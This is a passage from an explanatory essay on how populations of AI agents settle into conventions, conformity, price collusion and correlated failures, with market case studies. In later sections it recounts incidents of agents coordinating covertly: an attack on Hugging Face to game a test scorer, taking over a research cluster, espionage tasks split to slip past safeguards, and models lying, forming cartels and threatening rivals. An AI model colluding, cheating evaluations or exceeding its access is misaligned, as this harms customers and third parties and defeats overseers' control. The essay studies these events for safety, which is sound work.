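A group could also favour one letter when its members, tested alone, did not. In a version with only the letters Q and M, a new agent running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, which is not statistically different from half, so a safety test of a single new agent would have found no preference. After a match it nearly always kept its letter, and after a mismatch it nearly always switched. Once it had failed to match twice, it no longer treated the letters equally. With one such history it chose M 85% of the time, but when the letters in that history were swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. By the third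 turn, agents chose M 56% of the time, and each later success with M made the next more likely.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it took to change an established convention. The share needed, a direct measure of the convention's resilience, ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. One model abandoned the weaker letter even when no such agents were added. A company that hosts agents could use this test to measure how easily a small group of attackers could change a convention, but would have to repeat it for every model.

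It would also have to test groups of different sizes. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how models respond to every possible memory, then used those responses to simulate much larger groups choosing between two words. Larger groups were more likely to settle on the same word every time. The outcome became certain with as few as two agents in one case, but only with about ten thousand in another. In one case, individual agents leaned towards one word but groups of six or more leaned towards the other, so a trial with five agents would have missed the reversal.

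### Following the majority

Agents may also agree when nothing rewards it. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent one of two meaningless opinions. They then picked agents one at a time, showed each what all the others currently thought, and asked it to choose again. For nearly all the models, the chance of choosing the first opinion followed one formula:

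P = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m, the majority, is the share of agents that hold the first opinion minus the share that hold the second. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority.

If 60 of 100 agents hold the first opinion, m is 0.2. With β = 3, the next agent chooses that opinion 77% of the time, so the majority tends to grow. With β = 0.5, the next agent chooses it only 55% of the time, so the majority tends to shrink back towards an even split. The turning point is β = 1, above which positive feedback turns a small accidental lead into a large one.

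Complete agreement needs a stronger pull, equal to about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models the pull weakens as the group grows, so each of these models has a group size above which its agents almost never reach full agreement. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The pull in Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still strong enough for full agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested.

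More capable models could generally agree in larger groups, though the researchers timed a group of 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents only once. The choices were also meaningless, and each agent could see all the others' choices at once. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo said that the agents have a basic ingredient of cooperation but have not shown that they can work together on complex tasks.

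Completing a negotiation is evidently much harder for AI agents than copying a visible majority. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked agents to exchange messages and agree on a number. The agents often failed even when all of them were honest and none cared which number won, and larger groups failed more often. They usually failed by running out of time or stalling, rather than by settling on a corrupted value. Adding a few saboteurs lowered the success rate further.

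### Agreement that outlasts its cause

Following the majority can also trap a group in a position that its members would not otherwise choose. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, replaced the meaningless choices with 100 pairs of opinions on social and political subjects. Models lean one way on many of these, so the formula needs another number, h, for the strength of the lean:

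P = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

When β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent facing an evenly divided group chooses the favoured opinion 60% of the time, and the group drifts towards it. If 60% of the group already holds the other opinion, the pull of the majority and the agents' own lean almost exactly balance. If more than 60% hold it, the group moves further in that direction and settles with about 97% against the opinion that its members favour. The group therefore has two stable states, separated by a threshold at about 60%.

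When agents lean more strongly toward one opinion, the group can no longer get stuck on the other. With h = 0.3, an agent facing an even split chooses the favoured opinion 77% of the time, and the group eventually reaches that opinion from any starting point.

The experiments matched this pattern. In one, 50 agents running on the model Gemma 3 27B chose between classifying people by gender self-identification and by biological sex. When the group started evenly split, it always moved towards self-identification. The researchers then added 35 agents that never stopped supporting biological sex. The group switched to that option and kept it after the researchers removed the 35 agents. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the group went back to favouring renewables even after the researchers had added and removed 225 agents that never stopped supporting fossil fuels.

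This is hysteresis, as in the lake equation, and the researchers could produce it deliberately. They measured β and h for nine models and predicted fairly accurately how many stubborn agents would tip each group. More than 60% of the opinion pairs could trap a group of Gemma agents, compared with about 30% for ChatGPT agents.

De Marzo and colleagues call the trapped state "collective misalignment", which means only that the group opposes the view it would reach from an even start. It doesn't show that the view is wrong or that anyone has come to harm. The agents had no memory and didn't give one another reasons for their views. If they could argue, some might persuade the rest to change back.

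Discussion sometimes improves agents' answers. *Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) studied more than 10,000 communities of agents that exchanged messages and revised their opinions. On mathematics questions, agents with the correct answer had the strongest influence, so the communities became more accurate. On political statements, which have no answer to check, discussion often moved opinions to the right. Agreement may therefore be more trustworthy when agents can check a claim themselves, though even then it can be wrong. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports that models which did well alone on a simple visual test gave wrong answers under pressure from a majority.

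### Sellers that keep prices high

Agreement between sellers can harm all their customers. Suppose two sellers each pay $10 for an identical product, and 100 customers a day buy from whoever is cheaper. If both charge $15, they split the customers and each earn $250 a day. One could charge $14 and earn $400, but if the other then cut its price to $10, neither would earn anything afterwards. A seller that cares about future profit may prefer to keep its price at $15, even if the two have never spoken.

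Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs can discover this. Their programs used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method described earlier, and kept prices above the competitive level without communicating. Whenever one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while and then gradually raised them again. But these programs needed long, costly training and were easy for a competitor to exploit, so economists doubted that businesses would use them.

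Language models don't need that training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents set prices for competing firms. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that they cooperate or avoid price wars. The agents could see each other's past prices but couldn't talk, and didn't know the rival was also a program. They quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. The result also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model than those in the main experiments.

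Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions had a large effect on prices and profits. Profits came close to what a monopolist would earn when the instructions repeated that long-run profit mattered, but prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Fish and colleagues also paused some runs and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then set higher prices, which suggests that reasoning about avoiding price wars was one cause of the high prices.

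Anthropic found the same tendency with three to eight sellers. When the sellers had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

Such a market can be very stable because of negative feedback. If a price cut provokes a response that makes it unprofitable, the old price returns. No seller dominates and prices hardly move, so the market would meet several definitions of stability given earlier even though its customers paid too much.

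The high prices aren't inevitable. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers of identical goods. Agents that chose a price every round after seeing the full history of rivals' prices could keep prices high. Agents that received only summaries, and chose a range of prices to use over the next 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive level when they faced one another. How a company connects a model to its market can therefore matter as much as the model itself.

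Older learning programs, which don't use language models, usually ended up at competitive prices in the same market. But when both sellers learned only from their own profits, or by a similar trial-and-error method, half of the markets took more than about 600,000 rounds to get there, which is more than a year at one price change a minute. A mathematically stable outcome may therefore arrive too late to help current buyers.

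Differences between sellers can also break up collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) pairs an agent that values future profit with one that cares only about the current round, and finds that the impatient agent tries to undercut its rival. A real market would probably have more such differences than most of these experiments, and high prices might attract new sellers. But real sellers would have much longer to learn one another's habits, and they would have real profits to protect.

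### When many agents make the same mistake

Some agents act alike without having influenced one another. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 copies of a model started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 chose the same name for their first code branch. When agents were asked to write fiction on any subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When each agent in a group could build anything impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

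A repeated branch name does little damage, but the same habit could make thousands of trading agents sell the same share at once. In another of Anthropic's games, agents could do well by cooperating over many rounds, but each could gain briefly by cheating. They all chose the same plan and cheated in the same round, which sharply reduced their rewards. No agent had caused the others to cheat, so a regulator would not have found a ringleader.

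These agents shared a model and nearly identical instructions, and Anthropic expects agents with different histories and owners to vary more. But buying models from different companies may add less variety than one would hope. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes a study of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a four-option test, independent guesses among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time. The overlap was strongest among the largest and most accurate models, which companies are most likely to trust with important work.

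The 2025 "Artificial Hivemind" study found that different models often give similar answers. This matters most for open-ended tasks, where a single right answer can't explain the similarity. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) cites the study as evidence that a market with millions of participants can behave like one with only a handful.

Suppose two models each check 1,000 invoices, choosing one of four verdicts for each invoice, and each model gets 100 wrong. If their mistakes are independent, they are both wrong on about 10 invoices and agree on the same wrong verdict on about 3. If they get the same 100 invoices wrong and agree on 60% of them, they give the same wrong verdict on 60. Anyone who treats their agreement as confirmation would miss about 20 times as many errors in the second case, even though each model is just as accurate as in the first.

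Similarity between agents helps in some tasks and hurts in others. In the naming game, everyone gains by making the same choice, and agents that think alike can find it quickly. But when a charging station has too few places, agents do badly if they all choose the same thing. A population of identical agents might therefore agree easily on a technical standard and then overload whatever the standard gives them access to. Acting at random times could prevent the overload, but in the experiments by Mori and Johnson, no type of agent learned to act randomly at roughly the right rate, even after 100 rounds.

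### Do more capable models settle better?

More capable models did better in some further tests of working together, but not all. In one test, Anthropic gave an agent reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied, without warning it that a source might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the weaker Sonnet models fell to 62%.

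Another test gave four agents different facts about a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong choice, and the facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the problem wasn't too hard. The groups failed because they didn't share or trust the information.

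More capable models did not always cooperate more closely. When Anthropic asked up to 80 agents to build a computer game together in 12 hours, the older models kept making conflicting changes and then abandoning them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided this mainly by each working on their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and combined most of their changes successfully. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad. A low rate of conflict can therefore mean either that agents have learned to cooperate or merely that they have stopped depending on one another.

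Avoiding one another works well when the task can be divided. In a search for security flaws in 15 software projects, 45 Mythos Preview agents that shared a forum found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. The forum group used about four times as much computing, measured in the text it processed, and roughly half of the flaws it found lay outside the areas that the separate agents were told to search. Within those areas, the two methods were about equally efficient. But the forum agents specialised and built their own tools without anybody assigning them roles, which is a modest success for self-organisation.

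On this evidence, newer models are better at noticing deception, sharing what they know and ending a fight. More capable agents are no less likely to keep prices high, and they may be easier to lead into agreement in very large groups. Some experiments suggest they are also worse at sharing a scarce resource, but those experiments changed several things at once, so it is still unclear whether greater ability is the cause.

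A stronger test would mix models from several companies, give each agent a different owner with real money at stake, and run for months while the owners updated their agents. Researchers could compare groups with no shared rules, with a preset limit on use, and with a referee. They would need to record both whether the agents reached a settlement and how the owners and customers fared, since a truce or a steady price can leave owners or customers worse off.

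## Automated markets and AI agents already in use

Trading on financial exchanges is close to a test of whether many AI systems can stabilise on their own. For decades, rival firms' programs have traded there with real money, and nobody directs the whole market. Most of these programs follow fixed rules and are far simpler than today's AI agents, but they act faster than people can follow. Regulators have studied one of their worst failures in detail.

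### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within 36 minutes. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated together, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* gathers their findings. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, also examined the trading records of the E-mini, the contract in which the crash began. Its price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The crash went as follows, in New York time:

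1. At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the trading in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. Other firms bought contracts and sold shares at the same time, which carried the selling into the stock market.
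3. High-frequency traders rarely hold much for long, so they soon began to sell too. In one period of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.
4. By 2:45:28 the price had fallen 5.1%, and standing offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds.
5. When trading resumed, the price steadied. Over the next 23 minutes it rose 6.4%, which brought it back to roughly where it had started.

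The program set its speed by trading volume, which is a poor measure of how many people want to buy. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times as high as earlier in the day, so a program aiming for 9% of volume would sell nearly eight times as fast. Its own sales also added to the volume as traders resold the contracts. If each contract it sold led to five trades in the next minute, this loop alone would raise the volume by about 80%. With more than 11 trades per contract, the volume would keep growing until the program had nothing left to sell.

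Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. When only a few contracts remain at the best price, these traders take them before slower ones can, and the price moves. On a normal day this costs everyone else a little. It may also reduce the profits of firms that stand ready to buy and sell all day, so that they keep too little in reserve to absorb a very large sale. Kirilenko and colleagues could not measure this cost directly because the CFTC cut off academic access to the data after they published their first results.

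In 2015, American authorities accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of adding to the selling pressure in the 2010 flash crash with large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud the next year, but economists disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

### Did the market rescue itself?

The price was at its lowest when the pause began, so the pause looks like the cause of the recovery. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, the price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second on the sale of only 1,100 contracts. The Institute for Financial Markets explains that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause but could not complete a trade. This gave buyers five seconds to respond to a price that had been moving too fast for them.

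But the exchange bought nothing and set no price. The mutual fund's program kept selling for several minutes while the price rose, so other traders must have been eager to buy. A rule written in advance gave them time to react, and their buying raised the price.

Individual shares offer a comparison, because they had no common pause of this kind. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Most of these prices were also back to normal by 3:08. This suggests that the E-mini might have recovered without a pause, but only after a much deeper fall. The comparison is rough, because fewer people trade most individual shares, and the E-mini's recovery probably helped to raise their prices. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, so people still had to repair some of the damage.

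In June 2010 the SEC and the exchanges introduced a rule that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. At first the rule covered only the largest companies. In 2013 the exchanges began replacing it with bands around each share's recent average price. Nobody can trade outside the band, and trading pauses if the price stays at the band's edge for 15 seconds.

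These limits have a mixed record. On 24 August 2015, they caused nearly 1,300 pauses, many of them in funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders could not tell what a fund was worth while some of the shares it held were paused, and some funds sold for far less than the value of those shares. In March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread, a separate rule paused the whole market four times in ten days, for 15 minutes each time, after falls of 7%. Trading resumed in an orderly way, but the market still ended 16 March 12% lower because investors were responding to real bad news.

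China had tried a stricter version in January 2016, with a 15-minute pause after a fall of 5% and closure for the rest of the day after a fall of 7%. Investors who feared being locked in hurried to sell as prices approached the limit. On 7 January the market closed less than half an hour after it opened, and the regulator suspended the rule after four days of trading. A limit can therefore add to the feedback it is meant to stop. Pauses seem to work best when they are short and willing buyers only need time to react. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend such pauses, followed by an organised reopening, instead of a tax on fast trading, because they expect the cost of a tax to fall on slower investors.

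### A textbook for $23.7 million

In 2011, two Amazon booksellers' pricing programs kept raising the price of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology textbook, because nothing interrupted the loop between them. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the rival's, to be slightly cheaper, while the rival's program charged about 1.27 times the first seller's price. The rival may have charged more because it didn't own a copy and would have had to buy one after making a sale.

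Each full round multiplied both prices by about 1.27, so a price of $100 would pass $23 million in about 52 rounds. Baronchelli recounts that the biologist Michael Eisen watched the prices rise until the book cost $23,698,655.93. The price then dropped to about $106, presumably because somebody at one of the companies noticed.

In the stock market, a low price attracts buyers who think a share is worth more. Neither of these programs had an estimate of what the book was worth, and nobody bought it, so no customer's decision could correct the price. Either a price ceiling or a second multiplier below 1.0017 would have stopped the spiral. With the lower multiplier, each round would have reduced the price slightly.

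### Savers who all sell at once

AI agents that manage ordinary people's savings could all sell at the same time. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a market in which AI agents manage part of the money. Each agent forms a view of 20 large American companies, decides how much of each to hold, checks the client's risk and trades immediately. Kohli based the stock returns on data from 1990 to 2022, and the AI providers' market shares on figures from September 2026, when one company had about 80% of chatbot use.

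With that much concentration, the agents' opinions are only as varied as those of about two independent investors, however many clients they serve. Spreading the clients over very many providers would raise the equivalent number of investors only to about 3.5, because models from different companies also tend to agree.

This similarity of opinion did not cause market-wide selling in the simulation. An agent that prefers one company's shares sells another's to buy them, so shared opinions crowd money into the same few companies but hardly change the agents' total shareholdings.

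The market-wide selling came from rules designed to protect each client. Half the agents sold shares when prices became more volatile, and 30% halved their holdings after a loss of 15%. They all used the same method to measure risk, so many sold at the same time. Clients also consulted their agents more after large price moves, which increased trading just when the market was under stress.

In the worst 1% of five-day periods, the AI agents' trading lowered the index by at least 1.4% when they managed 5% of the market and by at least 2.2% when they managed 15%. Older automated advisers, which reviewed each client once a month and on different days, caused less selling even though Kohli gave them the same opinions. Depending on the share of the market managed, the minimum drop in those worst periods was 1.5 to 1.9 times as large with the AI agents as with the older advisers.

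Normal volatility was 19.5% a year without agents and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market, so a regulator who waited for larger everyday fluctuations would have had almost no warning of the danger. A lake manager might miss a coming collapse in the same way when there is no early signal.

Kohli then replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. In the fast crash of 2020, the agents deepened a 39.7% fall by 8.6 percentage points. In the slower decline of 2008, they made the fall slightly smaller, because they sold early and had begun buying again before prices reached the bottom.

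The next table shows how much several remedies changed the worst-case selling when agents managed 5% of the market.

| Remedy | Change in worst-case selling |
|---|---|
| Divide clients equally among ten AI providers | No clear change |
| Make each client's advice much more personal | 6% more |
| Spread each trade over five days | 24% less |
| Limit the agents' trading on days when they trade heavily | 35% less |
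| Give clients different risk thresholds | 52% less |
| Combine the last three | 63% less |

The best remedy depended on the rule that triggered the selling. When all the agents reacted to volatility, varying their thresholds reduced the worst-case selling by 65%, compared with 19% for slower trading. When they all reacted to losses, slower trading reduced it by 34%, and varying the thresholds made no clear difference. Clients already reached the loss limit at different times because they held different mixes of shares and cash.

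The strictest limit on trading reduced worst-case selling by 59%, but it interfered on more than half of all days. When Kohli combined a looser limit with slower trades and varied thresholds, the limit applied on only 0.7% of days. Active control can therefore intervene rarely if someone has first arranged for participants to react differently from one another.

Using many AI providers still limited the damage from a compromised provider. The index fell by up to 1.05% when Kohli fed false information to a provider with 80% of the agents, and by 0.19% when the provider had only 10%. Regulators worried about a hacked provider should therefore want many providers, but if they are worried about a general sell-off, they should look at the automatic rules. A measure based on the agents' combined trades explained 56% of the variation in later worst-case selling across simulated markets, while provider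 concentration explained none of it.

These results are very uncertain. Nobody yet has data on trading by AI agents at this scale, and Kohli's agents follow fixed rules rather than using language models. The simulation also leaves out investors who might buy when the agents sold too cheaply, or who might sell ahead of them and make things worse. When agents managed 5% of the market, the ratio comparing them with older advisers was 1.82 ± 0.79, so the true difference could be very small.

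The agents in the simulation also sold mostly in response to the same outside events, and their reactions to one another added little. Even under assumptions that favour a cascade, the estimated feedback would make a fall only about 6% larger. Kohli's model is therefore better evidence about correlated failure than about the kind of feedback loop that drove the Flash Crash.

### A market with no complaints

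Trade between AI agents can also go smoothly. In December 2025, Claude agents spent a week buying and selling belongings for 69 Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what price. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, bargained and made deals in the company's messaging system, and no person could step in.

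The agents made 186 deals with a total value of just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to exchange the goods. One employee's agent bought a snowboard identical to one the employee already owned. People rated the deals at about 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides and 1 and 7 meant very unfair to one of them. Of those surveyed, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

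Anthropic also ran three more versions of the market, whose deals did not count. In two of them, each person was equally likely to get Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, a weaker model. Sellers with Opus received $2.68 more for the same item, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference, so people with the weaker model could not make up for it with tougher instructions.

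The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. They rated their deals about as fair as everyone else did (4.06 compared with 4.05). Anthropic then showed people the results of all four markets and asked them to rank them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku.

With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Some people may therefore have noticed a difference that the survey was too small to detect. The evidence that weaker agents got worse prices is stronger than the evidence that nobody noticed.

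If people can't tell that a weaker agent is losing them money, a market could stay calm while money steadily moved to those with better agents. Customers normally correct a bad service by complaining or switching, but they won't do either if they don't notice the loss. This market also had unusually favourable conditions. The traders were volunteers and colleagues who would meet face to face, the sums were small, and their employer had promised that the exchanges would take place. In a market of strangers, agents would have more to gain by cheating.

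### Hackers who divided the work among agents

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking group using Claude for espionage. It called the group GTG-1002 and believed the Chinese state was behind it. The hackers had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Anderson explains in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that the hackers divided the campaign into tasks that looked harmless and gave these to separate Claude agents. Anthropic's safeguards failed to recognise that the tasks were parts of an espionage campaign.

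Anthropic investigated for about ten days, closed the accounts as it found them and warned the organisations affected. People had chosen the targets, so the agents were not organising themselves. Anthropic could stop the campaign because the agents ran on its own computers. It could not have done so if the hackers had downloaded a model and run it themselves.

### The agents that found one another

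In the most serious of the three incidents, agents organised themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of the usual safeguards reduced. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on an isolated virtual computer. The test included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of those 198 may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among the 198.

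The agents discovered they could leave messages for each other in a service that supplied software to all of them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how OpenAI's test was scored. Many already had the correct answer to their task but believed the scorer would reject it because they had cheated. They were wrong about the scorer, so the attack could not have improved their results.

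Nobody had assigned the agents roles, but one began handing out hundreds of jobs, and others passed parts of those jobs on. They agreed on signals for waiting and stopping, and some gathered information for the rest even though this ruined their own chances of passing the test. But agents sometimes ignored requests to pause and got in one another's way.

Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, compares the agents to a human tribe because they developed norms, made sacrifices and used identity badges to guard against impostors. The comparison describes their behaviour better than it explains it. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents work as a team.

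This is strong evidence that a population of agents can create order without direction from people. It also weakens the hope that AI systems will police one another. Some of the agents identified the attack as unauthorised, yet more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. Anderson knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. But these agents came from one company, had the same goal and had no incentive to report one another. The incident therefore did not test Brin's proposal, which depends on rivals who earn rewards for exposing misconduct.

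### How OpenAI noticed

OpenAI saw several warning signs before it understood what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported suspicious activity | Staff let the test continue |
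| 4 July | The agents' activity crashed the shared service | Security staff removed some access and rebuilt the service |
| 19 July | A security alert reported unusual activity involving credentials | OpenAI investigated and began to stop the test |

OpenAI's technical report on the incident disclosed the alert of 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). When OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, the rebuild happened to erase the message board. The agents created a new one the same day the rebuild was finished, because they were still stuck on the same tasks and still had a shared service to write to.

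Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Activity there fell sharply around 12 July, mostly because many of the agents, including the main coordinators, had reached the end of their runs. They had also found little that helped them deceive the scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. By the time OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, agents had also gained full control of one of its research clusters.

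OpenAI began to stop the agents 68 days after the first message appeared during training on 12 May. In the Flash Crash, the exchange's computers acted within moments because the exchange had decided in advance which price movements would trigger a pause. OpenAI also had alerts, but its staff had to work out what each one meant, and different people saw different parts of the problem. After the incident, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed some of its training and used more computing power to monitor its agents' reasoning.

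Two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, wrote the outside review. They spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the week of 7 to 13 July, so they did not check OpenAI's account of the earlier training or of how it responded. OpenAI could also remove unpublished information from the review, though the reviewers write that, apart from the removals they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

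In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a similar case. During a security test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pressured the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. According to Anderson, copies of the model in separate test runs had also coordinated through public code-sharing websites and used accounts that other agents had created there. Anderson considers this coordination less serious than that of OpenAI's agents, but it suggests that the behaviour isn't limited to one company's models, and that testing agents separately doesn't isolate them if they can all write to the same public place.

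### What spread between the agents

One of the four lessons Anderson draws from the three incidents is that a group can be unsafe in ways that its members are not. Hammond and colleagues had already described this possibility. Some of OpenAI's agents reasoned that they should continue the attack because their peers were doing so, which seems to support the lesson.

But Anderson adds that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. The board may therefore have brought together agents that were already misbehaving, rather than corrupting well-behaved ones. Researchers could test which explanation is right by randomly assigning agents to see either a board on which others were cheating or an empty one.

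Anderson also warns that many copies of a model may go wrong at once. Bad ideas could pass from agent to agent, or the agents could all read the same harmful text on a website or in a company's shared code. Tests of agent-to-agent spread have been fairly reassuring so far. Anderson cites a 2026 study in which Papadopoulos and colleagues examined the spread of misaligned ideas and behaviour and found the risk easy to reduce at present.

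This finding is consistent with what happened at OpenAI, because it concerns cases where somebody applies a remedy, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off monitoring systems for its test, according to Anderson. Anderson also suspects that researchers find it hard to invent the kinds of ideas that would spread in a real population. If so, the tests may make the problem look easier than it is. The study gives good reason to use the available remedies, but is weak evidence that agents will need none.

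The third lesson is more speculative. Anderson expects rogue groups to have more ambitious goals than the agents they start from, because agents with ambitious goals are more likely to need help. Groups that survive attempts to remove them would also tend to be the most persistent and the best hidden. OpenAI's agents did look for help mainly when they were stuck, but they kept to the modest goal of passing a test, and Anderson calls the evidence mixed. The board's return after OpenAI erased it is also weak evidence of selection, because the agents still had the same reason to create it.

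Finally, training that prevents one problem may cause another. Agents trained to follow a coordinator may be too willing to join a group that is doing harm, and agents trained to resist manipulation may become ruthless. Anthropic saw the second problem in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses. Its Claude models lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic traced this to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents. When it left that training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared, but the model may also have become somewhat more vulnerable to hostile agents.

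## Forms of control that have been proposed

OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face because it owned all of them. When agents have different owners, there may be no one who can stop them all. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings by how much governance the agents share.

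| Setting | Example | What people can do when something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One company's coding agents | The company shuts them down |
| Federated governance | Rival sellers' pricing agents in an online marketplace | The marketplace suspends a seller |
| Open environment | A shopping agent dealing with strangers on the internet | Each owner withdraws its own agent |

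Most proposals for control concern the last two settings. They range from protecting the things agents might damage, without directing anyone's behaviour, to creating a single authority over all the owners.

### Making attacks do less damage

Stronger defences let a world of many AI systems withstand larger shocks without anyone guiding it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, argued in the 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* for speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software. If small groups can easily defend themselves, they have less need of a powerful protector.

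The Foresight Institute looks for projects that could serve as "technology seeds" of a safe multipolar world. One model for such projects is seL4, the core of a secure operating system. It gives each program access only to the parts of the computer it needs, and seL4's developers proved mathematically that it enforces these limits. If an attacker breaks into one of 20 programs on such a computer, the other 19 should remain safe. Autonomous vehicles that used seL4 withstood attacks by professional hackers in a test for the US military.

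Foresight also wants to reward people who use AI to find security flaws, so that owners can fix them. But attackers can run the same searches, and they need only one unfixed flaw. Better defences also do nothing about harms that involve no attack, such as high prices or a gradual loss of human influence.

### Rules about identity, reputation and liability

A court can't fine an AI agent, because agents are not legal persons. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes "identity binding", verifying who a person or company is and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. The identity need not be public. A shop might learn only that an agent has a verified owner, while a court could obtain the name after a dispute. Certificates could also give some assurance about how the agent behaves.

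Payment companies already do part of this. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets the shop and the banks recognise when an agent, rather than the cardholder, has made a purchase. But nobody issues trusted identities to agents that people run on their own computers. Reid and colleagues compare this gap with the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by automatically issuing free security certificates. No organisation has the money and standing to do the same for agents. Cancelling an identity is also difficult, because nobody can notify everyone who might rely on it. Current systems instead make identities expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

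Reputation depends on identity too. An agent with a bad record can return under a new name or create hundreds of fake customers to praise it. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or one for every 88. A rating system that counts agents would give an owner with 1,000 of them 1,000 votes. Rating systems should count owners instead, and should also reward complaints, because AI systems that summarise reviews tend to give praise too much weight.

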